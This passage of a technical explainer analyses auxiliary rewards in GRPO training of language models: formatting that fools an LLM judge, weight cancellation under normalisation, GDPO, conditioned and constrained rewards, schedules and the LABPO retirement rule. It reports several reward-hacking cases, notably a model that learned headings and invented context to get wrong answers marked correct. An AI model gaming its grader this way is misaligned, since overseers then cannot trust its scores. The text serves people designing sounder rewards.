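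DeepSeek had a related problem with a reward for helpfulness, scored by a model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. The developers matched the responses in each pair for approximate length so that the scoring model wouldn't favor longer answers. Even so, *DeepSeek-R1* reports a run in which this reward rose while performance on competitive programming problems fell. Controlling for length had not removed all of the scoring model's unintended preferences. DeepSeek limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning.

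### When formatting fools the accuracy judge

The same problem can arise without a style reward if a language model decides which answers are correct. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on general-knowledge questions. GPT-4o compared each response with a reference answer, and the model received a reward of 1 if GPT-4o marked the response correct and 0 otherwise.

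After about 400 uneventful steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct jumped from about 5 to about 95 per cent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training. None of the other 15 runs, which used different models or mixtures of rewards, behaved this way.

To check the answers without GPT-4o, Su searched each response for the reference answer or its significant words. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, the results were:

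| Model | Marked correct by GPT-4o | Contains the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| After training | 31.3% | 6.7% |

The model had learned no more facts, even though the judge marked about six times as many answers correct. The post's summary describes the 6.7 per cent as a share of the "correct" answers, but the table gives it as a share of all responses. GPT-4o marked 47 of the 150 responses correct, and about 40 of those, or 85 per cent, lacked the reference answer. The jump to 95 per cent comes from the training curves, and Su doesn't explain why the final sample scored so much lower. Searching for words can also miss a correct paraphrase.

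The presentation had changed. On the type of question used in training, 59 per cent of responses now had headings, compared with at most 22 per cent in any other run, and more than half included a section of invented "key context". Repeated scoring can show that a judge is noisy but not that it is biased, and GPT-4o's mistakes were consistent. When Su ran it five times on the same SimpleQA responses, the share marked correct stayed between 32 and 34 per cent.

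Su then tested the effect of formatting directly. GPT-4o rewrote the untrained model's answers with headings and bullet points, with instructions to keep the content the same, and then judged them again. The share marked correct rose from 5.3 to 17.3 per cent. This is good evidence that formatting influenced the judge, if the rewriting didn't also correct any answers. Su reports no check for that, and GPT-4o would have known some of the facts.

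The results for the trained model are less clear. Su argues that rewriting barely helped it because its formatting already suited the judge. Its SimpleQA score did fall only slightly, from 31.3 to 30.0 per cent, when a different model did the rewriting. But the score rose to 41.3 per cent when GPT-4o did it, so the trained model's format wasn't the best possible.

Su later replaced the judge's long grading instructions with a five-line prompt that asks only whether the predicted and reference answers mean the same thing. The problem hasn't recurred in many further runs, but it had appeared in only one of the original 16. At that rate, 20 runs would all be free of it about 27 per cent of the time by chance. Su also uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, so a bias in it could raise both scores.

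A more direct safeguard is to give the judge only the extracted final answer, without headings or invented context. This suits tasks where the answer is a criminal charge or a prison term. For a full legal opinion, a program can remove the headings, bold text and bullet points before judging, but the judge will still be given any invented context.

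## Combining an auxiliary reward with the primary one

GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so an auxiliary reward with a tiny weight can still produce a full-sized update. This can happen even when the weight is too small for a well-formatted wrong answer to outscore a correct one, such as when a correct answer gets 1 and good formatting gets 0.1.

### When the weight cancels

If two of four wrong rollouts earn a format bonus of 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The formatted rollouts therefore have advantages of 1, and the others have −1. Cutting the bonus to 0.01 makes both the standard deviation and the distances from the mean ten times smaller, so the advantages are still 1 and −1.

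Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the general result. They train a small model on maths problems without an answer key, treating the most common answer in each group as correct. The reward is

R = 2g − 1 + λb

where g is 1 if a rollout gives the majority answer and 0 otherwise, b is an auxiliary score between −0.5 and 0.5, and λ is its weight, set to 0.1. If every rollout in a group gives the same answer, the first two terms are the same for all of them and disappear when GRPO subtracts the mean. That leaves

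advantage = λ(b − b̄) ÷ (λs + ε) = (b − b̄) ÷ (s + ε/λ)

where b̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the auxiliary scores, and ε is a constant of one millionth that prevents division by zero. The weight now appears only in ε/λ, which is negligible at any ordinary weight. With the four wrong rollouts above, the designer would have to lower the weight to two millionths to halve the advantages.

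The weight does matter when the primary reward varies within the group. Suppose one rollout is correct but badly formatted, one is wrong but well formatted, and two are wrong and badly formatted:

| Format weight | Correct, badly formatted | Wrong, well formatted | Wrong, badly formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.72 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| 0.01 | 1.73 | −0.56 | −0.59 |

With the smaller weight, the gap between the two kinds of wrong answer shrinks from 0.24 to 0.02, as the designer would expect.

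A formula from Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, covers both cases. When a designer adds the rewards before normalising, each one has an effective weight of

effective weight = chosen weight × standard deviation of that reward ÷ standard deviation of the total

If only the format reward varies within a group, the standard deviation of the total reward is the chosen weight times that of the format reward, so the effective weight is always 1. If several auxiliary rewards vary and the primary one doesn't, their relative weights still matter, but scaling them all down together has no effect.

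In a unanimous group, where every answer is right or every answer is wrong, any auxiliary reward determines the whole update. Such groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is 0.8 per cent when p is 0.5 and 66 per cent when p is 0.05. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied this formula to the measured solve rates of 215,608 maths problems and found that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be unanimous.

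Such an update is not necessarily harmful. Gwak and Ritter's best auxiliary score raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.08 points over the same method without it. But if a policy can raise its auxiliary score through a shortcut, updates from unanimous groups will reinforce that shortcut at full strength.

### Testing smaller weights

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested whether lowering the auxiliary reward's weight would prevent a collapse. The models played ALFWorld, a text game in which they carry out household tasks in up to 50 steps, and received a reward of 10 for completing a task. They also predicted what they would observe next, and received an auxiliary reward for any improvement in accuracy from one step to the next.

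With auxiliary reward weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, a 4-billion-parameter model ended training with a success rate of 0 or 1 per cent. In groups where every attempt failed, the advantages were about the same size at all three weights. The model had drifted towards familiar, predictable situations, where it predicted its observations perfectly but completed no tasks.

Wang also tried several remedies, using a weight of 0.1 in each run with the prediction reward:

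| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, groups with no successes removed | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% |

Omitting the division prevented the collapse, though the last two rows suggest that the prediction reward contributed nothing. Without the division, the format bonus in the first example gives advantages of ±0.05 at weight 0.1 and ±0.005 at weight 0.01.

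Removing the failed groups worked less well, partly because it discarded many rollouts. It also requires filtering on the primary reward. A filter on the total reward would keep these groups, because even a tiny bonus makes the totals within a group differ.

Wang's setting probably exaggerates the problem compared with training on single answers. The software normalised up to 200 individual steps together, which allowed advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction. In a group of four single answers, no advantage can exceed 1.73.

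### Normalising each reward separately

Adding the rewards first also loses information. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rollout's advantage under GRPO depends only on its total reward if the other rollouts in the group stay the same. GRPO therefore can't distinguish a correct, badly formatted answer from a wrong, well-formatted one if both rewards have the same weight.

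Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose a different order of operations. Their method, developed at NVIDIA, works as follows:

1. Normalise each reward separately within the group, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply the results by the chosen weights and add them.
3. Normalise these sums across the whole training batch.

Suppose a group has two rollouts, and the correctness and format rewards are each 1 or 0. The first rollout gets 0 on both. If the second gets 1 on only one of them, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it gets 1 on both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and 1 in both cases. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −1 and 1 in the first case but −2 and 2 in the second, because the better rollout gets an advantage of 1 from each reward. Liu and colleagues use the sample formula for the standard deviation, so they report 0.71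 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2.

GDPO doesn't distinguish between every combination of rewards. Liu and colleagues give an example with three rollouts, in which one reward is 1, 1 and 0 and the other is 0, 0 and 1. Every total is 1, so GRPO produces no update. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are also all zero, although Liu and colleagues state that they would be non-zero. The first reward normalises to 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 and the second to −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41, so they cancel for every rollout.

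GDPO can separate rollouts with equal totals when the rest of the group differs, as in this group of four:

| Rollout | Total | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, badly formatted | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

The correct rollout now ranks first, but only because correctness is rarer than good formatting in this group. If two rollouts were correct and the only well-formatted one was wrong, the wrong one would get 0.73 and the correct ones 0.42 each. A designer who cares more about correctness still has to give it a larger weight.

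GDPO applies the weights after normalising within the group, so they usually have the expected effect. For the four wrong rollouts, a format weight of 0.1 gives ±0.1 before the batch step, and 0.01 gives ±0.01. The batch step could still cancel the weight if no group in the batch contained both right and wrong answers, because format would again be the only reward that varied. This could happen early in training on a very hard task.

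### The tool-calling results

Liu and colleagues compared the methods by training models to call external software tools. The format reward was 0 or 1, while the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names and parameters matched the reference. Each result is the average of five training runs:

| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
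| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO modestly improved both measures for both models. Omitting the division had rescued Wang's agent, but here it left the smaller model with no correctly formatted outputs.

The ranges of the rewards may explain this result. Correctness could differ by up to 6 between two rollouts, and format by only 1. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies format differences in groups whose correctness scores are similar. Without that amplification, the large correctness differences dominate training. Amplification can therefore help a model learn a format it rarely produces, though it also makes a gameable bonus dangerous.

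The unequal ranges may also account for some of GDPO's advantage. *MO-GRPO* (2025), which proposes a similar normalisation, found that GRPO favours the high-variance rewards in a sum. GDPO puts all the rewards on the same scale, so rescaling the correctness reward to 0–1 might have achieved part of the gain.

Whether to keep the division also depends on how noisy the rewards are. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing it improved training with noisy, continuous scores but made little difference for maths answers marked right or wrong.

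Other researchers' evidence on separate normalisation is mixed. It prevented the collapse in Wang's experiments, but two runs had final success rates of only 27.9 and 32.1 per cent, both lower than matching runs without the prediction reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few graphics processors, lists a similar method among the ideas that failed.

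GDPO also applies each reward's advantage to the whole response, although a format checker may examine only a few tokens. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate which tokens matter to each reward by running the model on its own response with and without the information the checker uses. Tokens whose predicted probabilities change most get a larger share of that reward's advantage. The method outperformed their baselines on database queries, tool calls and instructions with several constraints.

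### Rewarding short answers

Liu and colleagues also trained three reasoning models on competition maths with a reward for brevity. A correct answer earned 1, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens earned another 1, whether or not it was correct. They cut responses off at 8,000 tokens during training but allowed 32,000 in the final tests.

The length reward was much easier to earn. For the smallest model, it reached nearly its maximum within about 100 of the 500 steps, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered, more fully under GDPO than under GRPO. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a set of 30 hard competition problems, with the share of responses over 4,000 tokens in brackets:

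| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Liu and colleagues then tried smaller length weights for the 7-billion-parameter model. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 points. The share clearly rose under both methods only at 0.25. GDPO doesn't cancel the weight within a group, so cancellation can't fully explain why the smaller reductions had little effect.

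A simple calculation suggests another reason. Suppose a short solution is correct with probability p, a long one is correct with probability q, and the length weight is w. The short solution earns p + w on average and the long one earns q, so writing more pays only if

q − p > w

When the auxiliary reward has a weight of 1, a long solution never increases the expected total reward. At 0.5, it does so only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points, which few problems would allow. At 0.25, the threshold falls to 25 points, which longer solutions can exceed on some hard problems.

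### Gaming or a real trade-off?

Most of the result looks like a real trade-off, because the designers wanted shorter responses and got them. Before training, 85.6 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME responses exceeded 4,000 tokens, so cutting them off at that length would have left at most 14.4 per cent complete. After GDPO training, 99.8 per cent fitted within 4,000 tokens, and 53.1 per cent of all responses were correct. The model had learned to solve problems in far fewer tokens, but it lost 2.3 points of accuracy when tokens were plentiful.

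The other four benchmarks support this view. The same model's accuracy rose by 0.3 to 4.0 points on all of them under both methods, while overlong responses almost disappeared. The loss occurred on AIME, where the problems are hardest and the model had used the most tokens.

Some of the early dip may still have been gaming, since a policy can earn the length reward by giving up on a problem and guessing instead of reasoning concisely. A designer can't tell the two apart from the training curves, but could read short, wrong responses from the first 100 steps to check whether they contain a serious attempt.

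Training of the smallest model seems to have become unstable late in its GRPO run. After about 400 steps, correctness fell while the longest responses in each batch grew. Neither of the explanations above accounts for a loss of accuracy without a gain in brevity.

### Conditioned rewards

A conditioned reward pays the auxiliary reward only when the primary reward reaches a threshold. In the length experiment, a response of at most 4,000 tokens earned the extra 1 only if it was also correct. A short solution now earns p(1 + w) on average, so a long one pays if

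q > (1 + w)p

Suppose that on a hard problem the short solution is correct with probability p = 0.2 and the long one with probability q = 0.5. At a weight of 1, the original reward gives the short solution 1.2 and the long one 0.5, while the conditioned reward gives them 0.4 and 0.5. On an easy problem with p = 0.9 and q = 0.95, the conditioned reward still favours the short solution, by 1.8 to 0.95. The conditioned reward therefore encourages longer solutions only where the extra length greatly raises the chance of a correct answer.

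These are the accuracy results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 53.3% | 57.7% |
| MATH | 93.6% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 93.2% | 93.9% |
| AMC | 82.9% | 83.8% | 84.0% | 82.9% | 85.9% |
| Minerva | 49.8% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 53.2% | 53.4% |
| Olympiad | 58.2% | 60.2% | 59.7% | 59.1% | 60.8% |

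With GDPO, conditioning raised AIME accuracy above its starting level. With GRPO, it helped on AIME but slightly lowered accuracy on three of the other benchmarks. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the 2.3-point gain over the starting model is weak evidence of better reasoning.

Conditioning also allowed more long responses. The share of AIME responses over the limit rose from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent under GRPO and from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent under GDPO. Lowering the length weight now increased this share steadily, so the designer could use the weight to balance the two rewards.

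An auxiliary reward can also be conditional on something other than correctness, such as length. Ye and colleagues trained models to write image captions and rewarded clear, fluent writing only if the caption's length was within a set range relative to a reference caption.

### Where conditioning fails

A conditioned reward is only as reliable as the primary reward. In the run described earlier, headings and invented context led GPT-4o to mark wrong answers correct. A conditioned style reward would also have gone to those answers, increasing the reward for exploiting the judge's errors. Guessing causes a milder version of the problem, because a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions still gets the auxiliary reward about half the time.

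Conditioning an auxiliary reward on correctness doesn't fix a bad proxy. With a conditioned authenticity reward, for example, a model could still pad its correct answers with repeated citations. When every answer in a group is correct, this reward alone determines the update, and its weight cancels under GRPO because the advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation.

When correct answers are rare, a conditioned format reward provides almost no training signal. If 2 per cent of rollouts are correct, only 15 per cent of groups of eight contain a correct one, and only 1 per cent contain at least two, which GRPO needs to compare the formatting of correct answers. The reward therefore can't help a model that has yet to learn the format or the task. It is also redundant if the checker accepts only correctly formatted answers, because it then raises the reward for every accepted answer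 from 1 to 1.1.

Making the whole reward depend on several conditions can cause a similar shortage. Girgis and colleagues trained a driving model on a score that drops to zero if the car hits something, leaves the road or breaks certain other rules. Directly optimising this score lowered it from 0.651 to 0.612 on real driving scenes. When they treated three of the rules as separate soft constraints, the score rose to 0.774.

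### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that one type of extra reward never changes which policies are best. The designer chooses a potential, Φ, that assigns a number to every state. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text so far. Moving from state s to state s′ earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards and is usually 1 for language models. The theorem says that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the task's own rewards. It also has a converse. For any extra reward that depends on the states and actions but doesn't have this form, there is some task in which adding it makes every originally optimal policy suboptimal.

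When γ is 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the extra rewards for a whole answer add up to

Φ(end) − Φ(start)

The guarantee requires every finished answer to have the same potential, normally 0. The total shaping reward is then −Φ(start), which is the same for every answer to a given prompt. If Φ rises by 0.1 when the model writes the correct tags, it has to fall by 0.1 when the answer ends.

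The theorem doesn't cover a bonus for the final format, because the bonus stays in the total reward. Two answers to the same prompt can then have different totals, which can change the best policy. With a format bonus of 0.1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, using the format is the better choice as long as it lowers the chance of being correct by less than ten percentage points.

True potential-based shaping has no effect when GRPO scores only complete answers, because it adds the same amount to every rollout for a prompt and that amount cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. It can speed up learning only with a method that assigns credit to individual steps.

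Wang's prediction reward resembled shaping, because it rewarded the change in a score from one step to the next, and its total could never exceed its weight. But the score measured the model's own predictions, so the potential depended on the policy and the shaping theorem did not apply. Normalisation then amplified the rewards for individual steps, even though their sum was small.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

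Many auxiliary goals have a limit beyond which further improvement doesn't help. A designer may want at least 99 per cent of outputs to be valid JSON, or an average length below 2,000 tokens, and gain nothing from going further. In a constrained method, the designer sets the limit and an algorithm adjusts the auxiliary reward's weight, called a multiplier, during training. The multiplier rises while the policy violates the limit and falls once the policy meets it.

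Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, use this approach for response length. If L is a response's length and B is the budget for the average length, the reward is

reward = correctness − λ × max((L − B) ÷ B, 0)

After each step, the multiplier λ changes by η × (average length ÷ B − 1), where B is the token budget and η sets how fast λ adjusts. For example, if the budget is 2,000 tokens, the average length is 3,000 and η is 0.1 (a value chosen for illustration), λ rises by 0.05. Responses within the budget receive no penalty, because an earlier version that kept rewarding brevity below the budget pushed the model towards extremely short answers.

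LACONIC also caps λ at B ÷ (maximum length − B), so that a correct answer never scores below a wrong one. With a budget B of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000, the cap is 1. At that cap, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer within the budget.

On four maths benchmarks, this cut one 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens, while average accuracy fell from 51.1 to 50.3 per cent. Ordinary GRPO with no length penalty produced lower accuracy (48.4 per cent) and longer responses (3,484 tokens).

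Lowering the multiplier λ may not weaken the length penalty much, however, because LACONIC subtracts the penalty before GRPO normalises the reward. If every answer in a group is wrong and some exceed the budget by different amounts, λ cancels during normalisation. The pressure to shorten answers is then nearly the same at λ = 0.01 as at λ = 1, and it disappears only when λ reaches zero.

Girgis and colleagues avoid this cancellation within groups by normalising each reward before applying the multipliers. They tested the method on school maths, with correctness, format and whole-number answers as the constraints and brevity as the goal. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

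| Model size | GDPO | Constraints, rewards added first | Constraints, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 62.9% (297) | 64.0% (247) | 71.2% (293) |
| 3 billion | 77.0% (330) | 75.1% (335) | 80.2% (350) |
| 7 billion | 76.8% (127) | 73.1% (120) | 88.7% (257) |

The smallest model provides the fairest comparison with GDPO because response lengths were almost the same, and the constrained version was 8.3 points more accurate. The largest model gained 11.9 points, but its responses were twice as long, so some of the gain may reflect a different balance between accuracy and brevity.

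Treating correctness as a constraint is unusual, since most designers want as much of it as possible. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) also does this, shrinking the length budget as long as the model's performance stays above a threshold. *Leash* (2025), like LACONIC, instead maximises the task reward subject to a target for average length. This suits a legal model better, because further improvement in accuracy is always valuable.

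A constraint can also limit how far a policy games a proxy. If a designer requires 75 per cent of citations to be genuine, the pressure to cite more genuine provisions fades once the policy reaches that level. The policy can still get there by repeating a genuine citation, but it gains little from further repetition.

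## Deciding when to switch an auxiliary reward off

Auxiliary rewards often help most early in training. Several of the models described earlier learned their tags or boxes within a few dozen steps, after which a format reward could add little. If the designer leaves such a reward on, the policy can learn to game it during the rest of the run, but switching it off too soon may leave the property only partly learned. To time the change, designers set a fixed schedule, adjust the reward weights in response to training statistics, end the whole run, or use a rule that switches off one reward at a time.

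### Fixed schedules

A fixed schedule makes the weight depend only on the step number. He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, trained models to answer questions with a search tool. Their primary reward measured the overlap with the correct answer. Three auxiliary rewards covered the quality of the reasoning, whether the retrieved evidence was sufficient, and whether the model corrected its own wrong answers. To stop the model from favouring these over accuracy, they multiplied all three by

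a = 1 ÷ (1 + exp((t − 0.9T) ÷ 10))

where t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, a is 0.95 at step 871, 0.5 at step 900 and 0.05 at step 929. The auxiliary rewards therefore keep nearly their full weight for most of the run and then fade within about 60 steps.

This schedule came first or second on all four test sets. A steady linear decline did worst, by an average of 2.35 points of exact-match accuracy, perhaps because it weakened the auxiliary rewards too early. That gap is between two ways of removing the rewards, so it doesn't show that removing them is better than leaving them on.

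Under GRPO, fading a weight is also less gradual than it looks because, as explained earlier, the weight cancels in groups where only auxiliary rewards vary. The formula above never reaches zero. At the last of 1,000 steps, a is still about 0.000045, which is enough to produce nearly full-sized advantages in such a group.

He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan avoided this by discarding groups in which every answer was right or every answer was wrong. Without that filter, their 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one test set fell from 41.0 to 18.8 per cent. A model trained with neither the filter nor the auxiliary rewards scored 36.4 per cent. These results are consistent with auxiliary rewards determining what the model learned from the unanimous groups, although the runs also differed in other ways. A designer who phases out a reward under GRPO should therefore set its weight to exactly zero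 at the end.

*ToolRL* (2025) compares sudden and gradual changes for models that learn to call software tools. Correctness normally ran from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1. In the sudden version, correctness had a third of its normal scale for the first 30 steps, roughly a quarter of the run. It then returned to full scale while format dropped to half. The gradual version started with equal scales and moved steadily towards correctness. The table gives overall accuracy:

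| Model | Constant scales | Correctness at a third throughout | Sudden switch | Gradual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.2% | 39.5% | 38.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.0% | 51.8% | 50.7% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1% | 42.5% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

The researchers conclude that abrupt changes disrupt training. But the sudden version used the same scales for its first 30 steps as the runs in the third column, which also did badly, so giving correctness too little weight early on could explain the drop in performance just as well. Much of the smallest model's drop came from requests that none of the available tools could serve. It recognised 56.4 per cent of these with constant scales and only 10.6 per cent after the sudden switch, while its accuracy on one set of ordinary calls stayed at 78.0 per cent.

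The same researchers also tested a reward for longer reasoning, with a target length that either stayed at 512 or rose gradually to 1,024. The fixed target lowered the two Qwen models' accuracy by 13.0 and 4.1 points, and the rising target lowered it by 17.7 and 4.7. Llama's accuracy changed by less than a point with either target. Longer reasoning didn't help with this task, so no schedule for rewarding it was likely to work.

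Some rewards need a late start instead. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, trained a model to summarise an image as a list of facts and then answer a question from the list alone. A correct answer earns a brevity reward of

1 ÷ (1 + λ × relative length)

where the relative length of an average list is 1. The penalty strength λ rises in a straight line from zero during a warm-up period, so the model can learn to write useful lists before training pushes it to shorten them. If λ ends at 1, a correct answer from an average list earns 1 at the start and 0.5 after the warm-up, while one from a list half as long ends at 0.67. The same warm-up phases out other rewards. As the weight on answering from the list rises from 0 to 1, the weight on the format reward and on answering from the image falls from 1 to 0. Chen and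 colleagues report accuracy similar to or better than their baselines, with fewer tokens than image captions need, but these results are for the method as a whole.

A schedule can also change a limit instead of a weight. Yang and colleagues describe a method called ThinkPrune, which gives no reward to responses over a length limit and lowers that limit with each round of training.

All these schedules require the designer to guess the timing in advance. A pilot run helps, but a larger model or harder questions can change how quickly the policy learns each property.

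### Weights that follow training

An adaptive method sets the weights from measurements taken during training. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, use the coefficient of variation, which is a reward's standard deviation divided by its mean. They compute it for each reward in every batch and make the weights proportional to it. If a share p of rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the coefficient is

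√((1 − p) ÷ p)

Suppose 98 per cent of rollouts have the right tags and 40 per cent have the right answer. The coefficients are then 0.14 and 1.22, so the format reward gets about 10 per cent of the total weight. The method therefore reduces the weight of the format reward as the model masters the format, without a preset schedule.

Weighting rewards by how much they vary can shift weight towards an auxiliary reward. In He, Bi and colleagues' tool-calling runs, correctness levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps while the model was still learning the format, so the format reward gained weight, which helped the model learn the format sooner. This shift is a risk when the policy can game the auxiliary reward. If only some rollouts use the shortcut, that reward continues to vary and keeps a large weight, even when the primary reward has stalled.

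Adaptive weights raised tool-calling accuracy only slightly across two model sizes, by 0.1 and 1.0 points with GRPO and by 0.2 and 1.0 points with GDPO. These figures average four evaluations of each model, which reduces noise from testing but not from training. However, the method added less than 3 per cent to the time per step.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, adjust the weights during training using each reward's gradient, which is the change that reward would make to the model's parameters. A reward's weight increases when its gradient is large and points the same way as the others. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths with equal initial weights for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. With GRPO,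 accuracy was 83.6 per cent, equal to the best result with fixed weights, and responses averaged 650 tokens, compared with at least 831 for fixed weights.

This method added 159 to 189 per cent to the time per step in He, Bi and colleagues' tests. It doesn't remove a real conflict between goals. Lu and colleagues found limited gains with two other models, for which shorter responses always meant lower accuracy. It also doesn't distinguish learning from gaming, since an easy shortcut can produce a large gradient too.

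Lu and colleagues' other method multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the latest checkpoint improves on the best trade-offs found so far. In standard GRPO this factor should cancel too, because it is the same for every rollout in a group. The three GRPO runs with the factor differed from the matching runs without it by −0.7 to +1.8 points in accuracy and by up to 82 tokens in length. If the factor did cancel, those differences are due to chance and give a rough idea of how much two otherwise identical runs can vary.

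### Ending the whole run

Early stopping keeps the best checkpoint and ends training when a held-out score stops improving, without requiring a decision about individual rewards. It is used because of the over-optimisation curve described earlier, in which true quality peaks while the proxy continues to rise. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that true quality rises and falls in a similar way when a system uses a proxy to choose among finished answers, along with an algorithm for estimating where the decline begins. That result doesn't cover changes to the model's parameters during training.

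Training can collapse without an auxiliary reward. When He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan trained a model on answer quality alone, its reward dropped sharply partway through the run, then recovered slowly without returning to its initial level. There was no auxiliary reward to switch off, but stopping before the drop would have kept a better model.

Choosing the best checkpoint also makes a run look better than it is. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) describes runs of 150 and 180 steps, with an evaluation on 500 held-out problems every 30 steps, and reports both the final score and the peak. The gap between the two shows how much a result may depend on choosing the checkpoint. The paper gives the 95 per cent margin of error for a single score as

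1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

where p is the score and N the number of problems. For a score of 77 per cent on 500 problems, the margin is 3.7 points either way, so the peak of five or six evaluations can easily be a lucky one.

The main drawback of early stopping is that it also ends useful training. A policy that has nothing more to gain from the format reward might still have a lot to learn from the accuracy reward.

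### Retiring one reward at a time

Hu and colleagues retire auxiliary rewards individually. Their method, Lifecycle-Aware Backtrackable Policy Optimization (LABPO), puts the six legal rewards described in earlier sections in a fixed order: tags, JSON, citation format, tone, authenticity of citations, and support for the conclusion. It then works as follows:

1. Score the starting model on the development set, save it as a checkpoint, and switch on the first auxiliary reward.
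2. Train with GRPO on the primary reward plus that one auxiliary reward.
3. Score the policy every 100 steps. If the score equals or beats the best one since the auxiliary reward came on, save a checkpoint.
4. From the fourth of these evaluations onwards, compare the best score so far with the best score as it stood four evaluations earlier. If it has risen by less than 0.0005, retire the auxiliary reward.
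5. Roll back to the best checkpoint from that reward's active period.
6. Switch on the next auxiliary reward and repeat from step 2, with the restored checkpoint's score as the new starting score.
7. After retiring all six, train on the primary reward alone. If the score stalls by the same rule, restore the best checkpoint from this phase and finish.

Training also finishes once the step counter reaches 3,000. A rollback restores this counter along with the model's parameters, the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule, so discarded steps don't count towards the 3,000. The optimiser stores running averages of recent gradients, and if these weren't restored, they would keep pushing the policy in directions learned under the retired reward.

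Running one auxiliary reward at a time prevents the six from interfering with each other. A reward that is switched off also has no influence on training, while one whose weight is gradually reduced still has some.

The following scores are invented to show the rule at work:

| Step | Score | Best so far | Rise over four evaluations | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7667 | 0.7667 | – | Continue |
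| 100 | 0.7690 | 0.7690 | – | Continue |
| 200 | 0.7702 | 0.7702 | – | Continue |
| 300 | 0.7698 | 0.7702 | – | Continue |
| 400 | 0.7695 | 0.7702 | 0.0035 | Continue |
| 500 | 0.7699 | 0.7702 | 0.0012 | Continue |
| 600 | 0.7700 | 0.7702 | 0 | Retire |

The seventh score triggers retirement of the current auxiliary reward. The method restores the policy to its state at step 200, discarding 400 steps of training. The next auxiliary reward starts with the counter at 200 and a score of 0.7702 to beat.

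The rule can also keep a reward on for a very long time. A rise of 0.0005 every 400 steps totals less than 0.004 over the entire run, but it would keep the first reward active until the end, so the other five would never start.

### The cost of rolling back

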